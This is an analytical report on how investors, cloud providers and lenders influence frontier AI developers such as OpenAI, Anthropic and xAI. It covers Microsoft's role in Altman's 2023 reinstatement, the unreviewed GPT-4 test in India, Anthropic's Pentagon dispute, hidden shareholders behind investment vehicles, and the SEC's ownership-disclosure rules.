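On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to dismiss Altman. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had prepared a report for the others. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI, according to coverage of the Musk trial by the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's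 *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that Altman resisted oversight and that the board doubted what he told it. She and fellow director Helen Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter a year earlier, according to depositions that GeekWire read. The dispute was therefore partly about safety, because directors can't ask whether a launch is safe if they don't know about it.

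Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and built its own AI products on OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the partnership meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He had no say in Altman's dismissal and told the court that he never got a clear explanation for it. His main aim was to keep OpenAI's staff from scattering to Google, Musk's xAI or a new company of Altman's. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

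Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and published accounts of its contractual veto do not mention the choice of chief executive. It could, however, hire OpenAI's staff. By the evening after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that matching the staff's pay and the OpenAI shares they had not yet earned would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella announced the next night that Microsoft was ready to hire them.

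Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive on 21 November with a new board, and Toner and McCauley resigned. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" because it made the staff's threats more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Her sworn account, as one of the people who had to decide, comes closer than almost any other public evidence to showing that a backer changed a decision about who oversees a frontier AI developer.

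Microsoft also had a say in who replaced the departing directors. Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott. GeekWire obtained an unredacted version of the messages during the trial. Nadella and Scott rejected Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella acknowledged in court that he opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

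Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. Smith thought Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, was too risky a choice for the board, but Summers joined after Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could accept him.

None of the people Microsoft suggested as directors had a background in AI safety. Nadella testified that he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that he wanted directors mature enough to "make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the ones they replaced, according to Piedmont Exedra. Nadella said that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his advice. His account of Altman's role fits the CMA's finding that Microsoft's contact about new directors went through Altman, though Microsoft's objections in the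 messages were specific.

The staff might have forced Altman's return without Microsoft. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that they would resign. Sutskever testified that he reversed his vote because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Employees also had money at stake. Press reports at the time described a planned purchase of their shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, and named Thrive among the investors who wanted Altman back.

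Campbell had a different reason for signing the staff's letter calling for Altman's return. She feared that without him her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a trial report on the site Sarkari Forms. Most likely, Microsoft made the revolt much harder for the board to wait out but did not start it.

GeekWire cautions that Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his case, and Toner has a reason to blame outside pressure for the board's defeat. The text messages and Nadella's answers are harder to discount because they come from Microsoft's side.

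### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the board reviewed models before their "first release or downstream deployment" and had reviewed GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023.

Before that release, Microsoft wanted to test GPT-4 on Bing users in India. OpenAI reportedly advised against it. Microsoft already had the model, so it did not need OpenAI's cooperation, and it ran the test without clearance from the joint board. This account comes from a *New Yorker* investigation, as summarised by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. McCauley heard about the test informally after a meeting of OpenAI's directors at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely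 ignored".

Some users in India had noticed the chatbot long before reporters did. Fortune (2023) found a complaint dated 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's support forum, in which a user said a chatbot named Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not verify the chatbot's replies, and it remained unclear which model had produced them, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. In early 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models".

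Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had, Madhyamam reports. The separate claim that Microsoft skipped the joint board comes from the *New Yorker* and from Campbell, who testified to it in the Musk trial, according to CryptoRank's *Inside OpenAI's safety crisis*. Campbell was a witness for Musk, but she had worked on safety at OpenAI and had little obvious reason to invent the claim.

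A misunderstanding could explain some of this. Engineers who saw the test as a small experiment may not have thought it needed a review, although Microsoft's own description of the joint board suggests it did. The reported facts are also hard to reconcile. Madhyamam writes that Microsoft did not disclose the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time, but if OpenAI advised against it, somebody there knew about it in advance.

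Microsoft did not have to change OpenAI's mind, because a backer with a working copy of a model can decide for itself whether to release it. The developer's caution restrains the backer only if the two have agreed on a review and somebody enforces the agreement. FTC staff found that several of the partnerships they examined gave the cloud provider access to the developer's models, so other backers could also override a developer's caution. The India test shows that even a jointly run safety board may not prevent this.

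### The Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's investors

In early 2026 the Pentagon, a customer of Anthropic, put pressure on Anthropic, whose investors had to choose between backing the company and urging it to settle.

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these facts from the opinion of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

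Military officials had threatened to cancel the contract, to use a Cold War-era law to compel Anthropic's cooperation, or to label the company a supply chain risk, as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*. Losing the contract would not have hurt much, because it was worth up to $200 million, or about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The label was more dangerous, because Hegseth claimed it would require all government contractors to stop using Claude in any part of their business. Anthropic disputed this, but it depended heavily on sales to businesses.

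Investors assured Anthropic of their support while pressing it to settle its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*. They wanted to keep the military from banning its contractors from using Claude. Two venture firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, spoke to Anthropic's executives and to other investors, and some investors called their contacts in the Trump administration. A few were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised Pentagon officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". In Reuters' account, none of the investors asked Anthropic to allow the two prohibited uses.

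Amazon behaved more cautiously than its stake in Anthropic might suggest. Anthropic was the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Claude had reached the military's classified work through a deal with Amazon's cloud business. But *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that when Anthropic came up at a meeting between Hegseth and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, Jassy declined to take its side, according to two people briefed on the meeting. Jassy also discussed the dispute with Amodei, but his advice is not public.

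Amazon belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members also include Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI. In a letter dated 4 March, the council wrote that it was concerned by reports that the department might impose a supply-chain designation over a procurement dispute. The letter did not name Anthropic, and because it came from the whole group, it carried little risk for any one member.

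*Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) reports the views of six Anthropic investors, who disagreed with each other. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it, but thought Anthropic had to be realistic about adversaries with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would help Anthropic, and that the company had done the right thing even if the dispute didn't help. Mathews notes that the largest investors would carry more weight than the roughly 270 others on the shareholder list.

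The investors had influence mainly because they could provide money in the future. Anthropic hoped to list on the stock market, and its employees were selling shares to investors. But the company had just raised $30 billion, and Aghion and Bolton's model would predict that a developer with plenty of cash would hold out. Amodei kept the two prohibitions, and Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

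This is good evidence that investors who wanted a settlement did not get one, but a weak test of how much power they had. They mostly asked for better diplomacy, and they were divided. Anthropic also had strong reasons to refuse that had nothing to do with its backers. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could not give in without alienating employees and customers who admired the stand, and Claude had become the most-downloaded free app in Apple's store. Supporters of diplomacy could point to OpenAI, which signed its own classified deal that week. Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

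The dispute then moved to the courts. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one designation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains.

The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and might cut off the software. It cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation, apparently the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic told Axios that it had not discussed specific operations with the military, or with partners beyond routine technical matters (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). The majority accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but held that the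 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and risking the label. If the ruling stands, a developer's usage limits could also cost its backers sales, since a cloud provider with military clients would have to keep the developer's models out of that work.

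On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

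### Musk's remark about reclaiming compute

Musk took the government's side in February, writing on X that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization", but by May he was renting Anthropic a data centre. Anthropic badly needed the capacity. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, Amodei said that the company had planned for tenfold growth but grew at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter. SpaceX had spare capacity because Grok was not popular enough to fill Colossus 1, which holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

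After the computing deal was announced, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take the computing back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that the press release contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. That matters less now than it did in May, because Anthropic later disclosed in filings that, from early 2027, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice to end the deal without citing any harm.

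A harm clause would matter mainly before the notice period opens, or if it let SpaceX cut off the computing immediately. In either case, it would be hard to settle who decides what harms humanity. Musk runs a competing developer, and he went from calling Anthropic "evil" to praising it within three months. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years and thought the main risk was that Musk would change his mind.

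Anthropic had made no safety decision that Musk wanted to reverse, and there is no public sign that SpaceX has reclaimed any computing capacity. The only source for a harm clause is Musk's post. He had other reasons to write it, because he was about to sell shares in SpaceX, had just reversed himself about Anthropic in public, and was in court accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning their mission. The threat can still have an effect without being carried out, because Anthropic's managers know that part of their computing depends on Musk's goodwill and may weigh that before, for example, publicly criticising Grok's safety record.

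### Nvidia and the chip export controls

Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic wants strict limits on national security grounds, and Nvidia loses sales because of them. In the spring of 2025, after Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia publicly accused it of telling "tall tales".

That November, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that would run on Nvidia's chips. The deal put Nvidia in a better position to quiet Anthropic, if it wanted to. Anthropic's public stance did not soften in the following months. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

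The timing suggests that the investment did not buy Anthropic's silence, but it does not show that Anthropic resisted any pressure. Nvidia may never have asked it to stay quiet. Anthropic also trains many of its models on chips from Amazon and Google, so Nvidia had less leverage over it than over most developers. Strict controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so supporting them served its commercial interest as well as its stated principles. The evidence consists entirely of public statements, so it would not show whether Anthropic lobbied less energetically in private after the deal, or left the subject out of a meeting where it would once have raised it.

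Amodei's speech in Davos evidently did not end the relationship, since Nvidia bought more shares when Anthropic listed.

### Why public disputes are a biased sample

Counting these cases would overstate how often developers stand up to their backers, because refusals are more likely to become public than agreements. If a backer quietly asks for a change and the developer agrees, neither has a reason to mention it. A developer that refuses may say so proudly, or an annoyed investor may call a reporter.

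Suppose backers press developers 20 times in a year. The developers give in 12 times without anyone outside hearing about it. They refuse eight times, and newspapers report four of the refusals. The public then sees only refusals, although backers got their way in 60% of their attempts. These numbers are invented, but any similar difference in publicity would make backers look less influential than they are. Investors' silence can also be misleading, since one Anthropic investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked investors to say nothing about the Pentagon.

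Lawsuits bias the sample toward evidence of influence. Musk's lawyers had every reason to pick documents that made Microsoft look powerful, so the OpenAI record probably overstates influence, whereas the Pentagon story may understate it. But lawsuits also reveal pressure that never caused a dispute. Mira Murati, who later became OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that a $100 million revenue target dominated the company's goals in 2022. She said Altman had told her the target was important for continued investment from Microsoft. According to her notes, he told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team and built up its business with companies.

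Nobody outside the two companies seems to have known this at the time, and the documents became public only in 2026. The evidence is hard to interpret because the staff heard about the condition from Altman, who may have found it a convenient way to motivate them, and because a revenue target is not itself a safety decision. Still, the theory of milestone funding predicts that pressure will reach staff this way, through a chief executive who passes on the condition of an investor they never meet.

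Nadella's messages about ChatGPT are a milder example. In January 2023 he asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for it. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that "sooner is best". OpenAI launched the paid version on 1 February, about when Altman had planned, so the message probably changed nothing. If Altman had been considering a delay to test the product further, the same friendly reply could have strongly influenced his decision.

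| Dispute | What the backer could use | Did it use it? | Did it change the decision? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dismissal of Altman, 2023 | Microsoft's offer to hire the staff | Yes | Probably, together with the staff's revolt | Sworn testimony and text messages |
| GPT-4 test in India | Microsoft's own access to the model | Yes | Microsoft reportedly went around the joint safety board | Microsoft's confirmation of the test; testimony about the missing review |
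| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Investors' access to managers and control of future funding | Some investors pressed for a settlement | No | Anonymous and named investors; a court opinion for Anthropic's refusal |
| SpaceX's computing for Anthropic, 2026 | Ending the lease | No, apart from Musk's public remark | No known decision was at stake | A post on X |
| Nvidia and export controls, 2025–26 | Investment and chip supply | No public sign of it | Anthropic's public position did not soften | Public statements |

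## Investors whose identity is hard to trace

Musk's lawyers could demand Microsoft's messages because Microsoft was publicly known to back OpenAI. Most backers are less well known. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that PitchBook had counted roughly 300 investors in Anthropic and 230 in OpenAI. Some had bought their shares from employees or earlier investors, and many were funds that manage other people's money.

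### How a name drops off the shareholder list

Suppose a Gulf state's investment fund wants a stake in a developer. It puts money into a venture capital fund as a limited partner, supplying cash but leaving decisions to the fund's manager. The venture fund invests in a special purpose vehicle, which buys the developer's shares. The developer's shareholder list then shows the vehicle but not the two funds behind it. The managers of the vehicle and the venture fund each know who their own investors are, but usually neither has to tell the public.

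The state fund can use several such routes at once. In this invented example, it ends up with 6% of the developer.

| Name on the shareholder list | Share of the developer | Who is behind it | State fund's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 4% | A venture fund owns all of it; the state fund supplied 75% of that fund's money | 3% |
| Vehicle B | 4.5% | A different venture fund owns two-thirds of it; the state fund supplied half of that fund's money | 1.5% |
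| Vehicle C | 1.5% | The state fund owns all of it through a Cayman Islands company | 1.5% |

No investor on the list holds as much as 5%, the level at which a listed American company generally has to identify a holder. An outsider could find the 6% stake only by getting private records from the vehicles and the venture funds.

The state fund has a claim on 6% of the developer's value but can direct only 1.5% of the votes, because other managers vote the shares in vehicles A and B. SpaceX's *S-1/A* explains that SEC rules generally attribute shares to whoever can vote or sell them. By that test the state fund holds 1.5%, so it could lawfully stay unnamed even if the regulator knew about every layer.

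SpaceX's filing also contains a real example of split holdings. It lists Antonio Gracias, the Valor founder who sits on SpaceX's board, with 503 million Class A shares, held through thirty vehicles with names such as CV Consortio A LLC and VG AI Holdings L.P. The largest vehicle has 1.4% of the class, and together they have 7.3%. The combined holding is visible because SpaceX had to list the shares of its directors and of anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting stock, and it counted all thirty vehicles' shares as his because of his position at Valor. The footnote does not name the people who invested through the vehicles.

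This layering has been useful to developers. The law professor Anat Alon-Beck explains in *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that a vehicle can put thousands of investors behind a single "holder of record". A private company could therefore raise money from a very large number of people without reaching the shareholder count that would force it to publish its finances.

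As their listings approached, the developers began to object to special purpose vehicles. Anthropic (2026) tells would-be buyers that it does not permit these vehicles to acquire its stock, and that any transfer its board has not approved is void. OpenAI issued a similar but milder warning in May. Yet some of the Anthropic investors whom Mathews interviewed in March had bought in through such vehicles. Unless the board had approved those holdings, the investors may own nothing that Anthropic recognises. The ban does not stop a state fund from investing in a venture fund that holds Anthropic shares in its own name.

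### Lists that courts unsealed

Former Twitter employees sued the company, which Musk had renamed X Corp., over unpaid arbitration fees. The court's rules required X to identify everyone with a financial interest in the case. X answered that it belonged to X Holdings Corp. and that no publicly held company owned 10% or more of either. When the employees objected, X filed the full list under seal, and the journalist Jacob Silverman asked the court to unseal it. Fortune (2024) reported that X's lawyers replied that the company kept its owners' identities confidential "as a matter of routine practice and policy". Judge Susan Illston found "little more than conjecture" behind the argument for secrecy and released the list in August 2024.

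The list of X Corp.'s investors has nearly 100 entries, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Tech journalist, represented by RCFP attorneys, forces disclosure of X Corp.'s investors*. They include Twitter's founder Jack Dorsey, the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. X appealed, but by August 2025 the list had spread so widely that the appeals court dismissed the case.

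X's owners have since become part-owners of a frontier AI developer. In March 2025 xAI bought X with its own shares, valuing X at $33 billion and itself at $80 billion, according to Bensinger's *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, giving 0.1433 of its own shares for each xAI share. That deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). At those prices, a 1% stake in X would have become about 0.29% of the combined xAI and then about 0.06% of SpaceX, or less if xAI sold new shares between the two deals.

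SpaceX's prospectus would not name an investor that small. It lists only Musk under "5% Shareholders", followed by the directors and executives. So the list from the X lawsuit is still one of the best public guides to who has money in Grok. It doesn't show who has sold since, though, and some entries are funds with investors of their own.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained a second list, which a Delaware court unsealed in June 2026. It covers the clients of Tomales Bay Capital, a firm that bought SpaceX shares and sold interests in them through its funds. At least a dozen clients had addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia, and had invested between $800,000 and $40 million each from 2018 to 2021, years before SpaceX owned an AI developer. The firm's lawyer said that most, if not all, of the investors on the list were not citizens of Russia, China or any other "foreign adversary",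 and that some had only a mailing address in those countries.

Even a court order did not reveal who was behind every investment. HAL9001 Partners Fund I, a Delaware company, invested about $10 million, and nobody has said publicly whose money it was. AM FIG Cayman Limited, with an address in Doha, also invested about $10 million. Funds connected to Bracket Capital invested about $48 million. Tomales Bay's founder, Iqbaljit Kahlon, had told SpaceX that Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family, but the documents don't show whether the family's money went into these deals.

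### The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

Bankruptcy can expose owners too, because a court has to approve the sale of a bankrupt company's assets. In 2021 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic, according to The Block. After FTX collapsed, its managers sold two-thirds of the stake in March 2024 to around two dozen buyers for $880 million, Data Center Dynamics reported.

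The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which agreed to pay $500 million for 16,664,167 shares. The government of Abu Dhabi owns it, which is hard to tell from its name. Jane Street, the trading firm where FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried once worked, spent almost $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity spent $50 million.

ATIC bought about 57% of the shares on sale, or about 3% of Anthropic if FTX's stake was still 8% of the company. If ATIC had invested in Anthropic directly, a stake of that size could have stayed out of public documents for years.

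The evidence about who was kept out is weaker. The Block wrote that FTX had ruled out selling to Saudi investors, citing a CNBC report that relied on anonymous sources. Such a ban also works only on buyers the seller can identify. If one of the two dozen buyers was a fund with Saudi clients, its name would not have revealed those clients.

### Gulf state funds

In an internal message that *WIRED* obtained in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company planned to raise money from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. He admitted that this would "enrich dictators". "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. The message is good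 evidence that Anthropic wanted the money despite its reservations, but it doesn't show that any Gulf investor asked for something in return.

State funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi invested in Anthropic, according to the announcement on GIC's website. xAI named the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, among its backers in December 2024. MGX had also joined OpenAI's funding round that October. These holdings are public because developers like to announce large investors, and a state fund that leads or joins a round directly has little need for a separate investment vehicle.

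Abu Dhabi therefore has money in all three of the developers that depend on outside backers. A developer that fell out with Abu Dhabi, like one that fell out with Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia, could not count on a rival's backers to replace the money. This matters less for Anthropic now than when Amodei wrote to his staff, because its stock-market listing has since given it another source of money.

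### Lenders behind chips and data centres

A developer can also depend on lenders who own none of its shares. In chip leases like the ones Broadcom supports for Anthropic, a special purpose vehicle borrows the money for the chips and repays the loan with the developer's rent. The chips, which the developer needs to train and run its models, serve as collateral. If the rent stops, the lenders can generally claim the chips and rent them to another customer.

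*Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) described one such deal in June, when the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were offering it to other lenders. A vehicle was to buy about $36 billion of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The reported borrowing had three layers, of about $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion. Broadcom would cover some of the losses on the two senior layers if the chips lost value. Broadcom has since guaranteed up to $29 billion of debt, probably this vehicle's.

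The order in which lenders lose money affects who would put pressure on Anthropic. The senior lenders can look to Broadcom for protection, so Broadcom has more reason than they do to watch Anthropic. Holders of the $4.5 billion layer appear to have no such protection, so they would worry first if Anthropic's revenue fell. None of these lenders can order Anthropic to release a model, but a loan agreement may set conditions that a fall in revenue would breach. A long safety pause could then give lenders a chance to demand concessions. Lenders can also sell their notes, so even a complete list of their names could soon be out of date.

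SpaceX's prospectus shows how one person can hold several of these positions. Subsidiaries of xAI lease computing equipment from Valor under three agreements that require payments of about $20.2 billion, which SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees. According to *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026), an xAI subsidiary had sold chips to Valor and rented them back. SpaceX's auditor, PwC, concluded that the subsidiary had never given up control of the chips, which made Valor in effect a lender with the chips as collateral. SpaceX therefore had to record about $9 billion of debt to Valor, a firm run by one of SpaceX's directors.

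Gracias is thus a shareholder, a director and a creditor of the company that makes Grok. Roytburg notes that the filing doesn't disclose whether Gracias stayed out of the board's decisions on the leases. His formal power is limited, because Musk has more than 84% of the votes and SpaceX's guarantee makes a default less likely. The public knows about the leases because SpaceX had to report its dealings with directors. It would not have had to report dealings with a lender that had no board seat or large shareholding.

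### How much an unnamed investor can do

Most of the hidden investors that journalists have traced hold stakes too small to give them significant influence. At SpaceX's 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion, even the $40 million investment would have bought only about 0.12% of the company. Tomales Bay's lawyer said its clients were passive and received only the funds' financial reports, including quarterly valuations.

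Access to information may be worth more to such an investor than votes. In 2021 Kahlon offered a Shanghai company, Leo Group, quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to SpaceX and a chance to interview its chief financial officer, according to court records cited by ProPublica. Similar access to an AI developer could let an investor learn about an unreleased model or weaknesses in the developer's security. That would be a safety problem even if the investor never tried to influence a decision.

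There are also ordinary reasons for secrecy. Foreign investors often use Cayman Islands companies to save tax, and private companies rarely publish their shareholders' names. Some investors face a national security review, but US officials typically can't block small passive stakes, and since 2025 American companies have not had to report their owners to the Treasury. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, testified that he asked fund managers to avoid Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean investors.

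According to ProPublica, Kahlon testified that SpaceX found Chinese investors "acceptable" if they invested through offshore vehicles. ProPublica asked thirteen lawyers and other experts about this requirement. Twelve had never heard of an American company with such a requirement and could think of no purpose for it except hiding Chinese ownership. The thirteenth had heard of companies using it for that purpose.

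An investor's name on a list can help an investigator decide whose messages to request, but it can't show that the investor influenced anything. Prince Alwaleed's entry shows that he had money in X when the company gave the court its list, and the later mergers suggest that he has had an interest in Grok since 2025. To find out whether he ever discussed Grok's safety limits with Musk, an investigator would need their messages or testimony, as in the case of Microsoft's advice on OpenAI's directors.

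Publishing a name can also change who invests. Leo sent Kahlon $50 million for SpaceX shares in 2021 and then mentioned SpaceX in a regulatory filing, which the Chinese business press picked up. SpaceX had the purchase cancelled. In a letter to the Defense Department, US senators Warren and Kim quoted the reason as "discomfort with public disclosure of the Chinese stake". Nobody had shown that Leo wanted influence over SpaceX. Kahlon testified that offshore vehicles were acceptable, so other investors may have concluded only that they should hide their names better.

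## Disclosure rules in finance, defence contracting and medicine

In the invented example above, a state fund with a claim on 6% of a developer could lawfully stay unnamed, because US securities rules count only the shares an investor can vote or sell. Other fields require more disclosure. A contractor that handles American military secrets must tell officials about its foreign debts and customers as well as its shareholders, and a drug company may have to report a lunch it buys for a doctor.

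### Reports of holdings above 5%

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares has to file a Schedule 13D with the SEC, which publishes it. The filer must disclose its identity, the source of the money, its plans for the company and any contracts that relate to the shares. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) cut the filing deadline from ten days after crossing 5% to five business days. Filers then have two business days to report any material change, and buying or selling 1% of the class always counts as material.

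The rule *Determination of beneficial owner*, published in the eCFR, defines ownership broadly. A person who has the power to vote or sell a share counts as an owner, even if that power is indirect, through a contract or an understanding. The rule also counts shares the person has a right to acquire within 60 days, for instance by converting a note. Someone who sets up a trust to avoid reporting still counts as the owner.

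Investors who act together as a group must add up their holdings. On 17 November 2026, SEC staff narrowed how this applies to private share sales (SEC 2017 and later updates). Investors do not become a group just by negotiating a purchase jointly, even if they use one lead investor or one law firm.

Investors who are not trying to influence control of the company can file the shorter Schedule 13G. Banks, insurers and fund managers generally have until 45 days after the end of the quarter to file. Other passive investors have five business days, and can no longer use the form once they reach a 20% stake. Investors who already held their shares when the company listed also have until 45 days after the quarter ends, and do not have to declare that they are passive. So an early investor in a company that listed in November 2026 can wait until mid-February 2027 to file.

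The rules on which schedule a shareholder must file are the closest finance comes to making investors report that they have used their leverage over a company. According to the SEC staff guidance, a shareholder can tell managers what it thinks and how that may affect its vote, and still file the short-form Schedule 13G. A shareholder that "exerts pressure on management" to adopt a specific measure may lose the right to use the short form. An investor that changes its purpose in this way must file a Schedule 13D. According to Deloitte's *Regulation 13D-G*, a consolidated text of the rules, it cannot vote the shares or buy more until ten days after it files.

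The rule does not cover non-voting stock, because its definition of an equity security excludes "securities of a class of non-voting securities". An investor could own every non-voting share in a company and press its managers daily without filing anything. Stock that gains a vote only when the holder sells it to someone else is probably excluded too, since the holder never has a right to acquire the vote.

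Penalties for late filing are usually modest. Klein and Schwartz (2017) describe charges that the SEC brought in September 2014 against officers, directors and major shareholders who had reported late. In a similar sweep ten years later, 23 people and companies agreed to pay just over $3.8 million in total. The gain from filing late can be far larger. In January 2025 the SEC sued Elon Musk, alleging that he had reported his Twitter stake 11 days late and had saved at least $150 million by buying more shares before the price rose.

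The SEC expected about 71,500 filings a year under the revised rules, with fees for outside lawyers and other professionals totalling roughly $126 million. That is under $1,800 a filing, so cost is a weak argument against requiring similar disclosure from a developer's largest backers.

### Dealings with insiders and material contracts

Investors are responsible for filing Schedules 13D and 13G, and companies have their own duties under Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what company filings must contain.

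Item 403, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Security ownership of certain beneficial owners and management*, requires a company to provide a table of everyone it knows to own more than 5% of any class of its "voting securities". If a holder's shares are in a voting trust, the company must also name the trustees and outline their powers, according to FindLaw's *Security ownership of certain beneficial owners and management*.

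Item 404 covers related-party transactions, or deals between a company and its insiders. eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* requires a company to describe any deal above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest, if it took place since the start of the company's last financial year. The description must include the person's name and the amounts. A company that is listing its shares has to go back two more years. The company must also explain how it reviews such deals and identify any that were not reviewed.

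Related persons are directors, executive officers, their close relatives, and shareholders "covered by Item 403(a)". Item 403(a) does not cover holders of non-voting stock, such as Amazon and Google at Anthropic.

A second gap for lenders is that a company need not describe a loan from a large shareholder, even one with voting rights, unless the shareholder is also a director or officer or a relative of one. A 10% shareholder with no board seat could have financed SpaceX's chips as Valor did without appearing in the company's disclosures.

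For the purposes of US securities law, the Code of Federal Regulations (2004) defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". Item 404 doesn't use that definition to decide which investors it covers. The US accounting standard on related parties, ASC 850, is broader than Item 404 and includes anyone who can significantly influence a company's management or operating policies. A non-voting backer can therefore appear in the notes to the accounts if the company concludes that the backer has that much influence.

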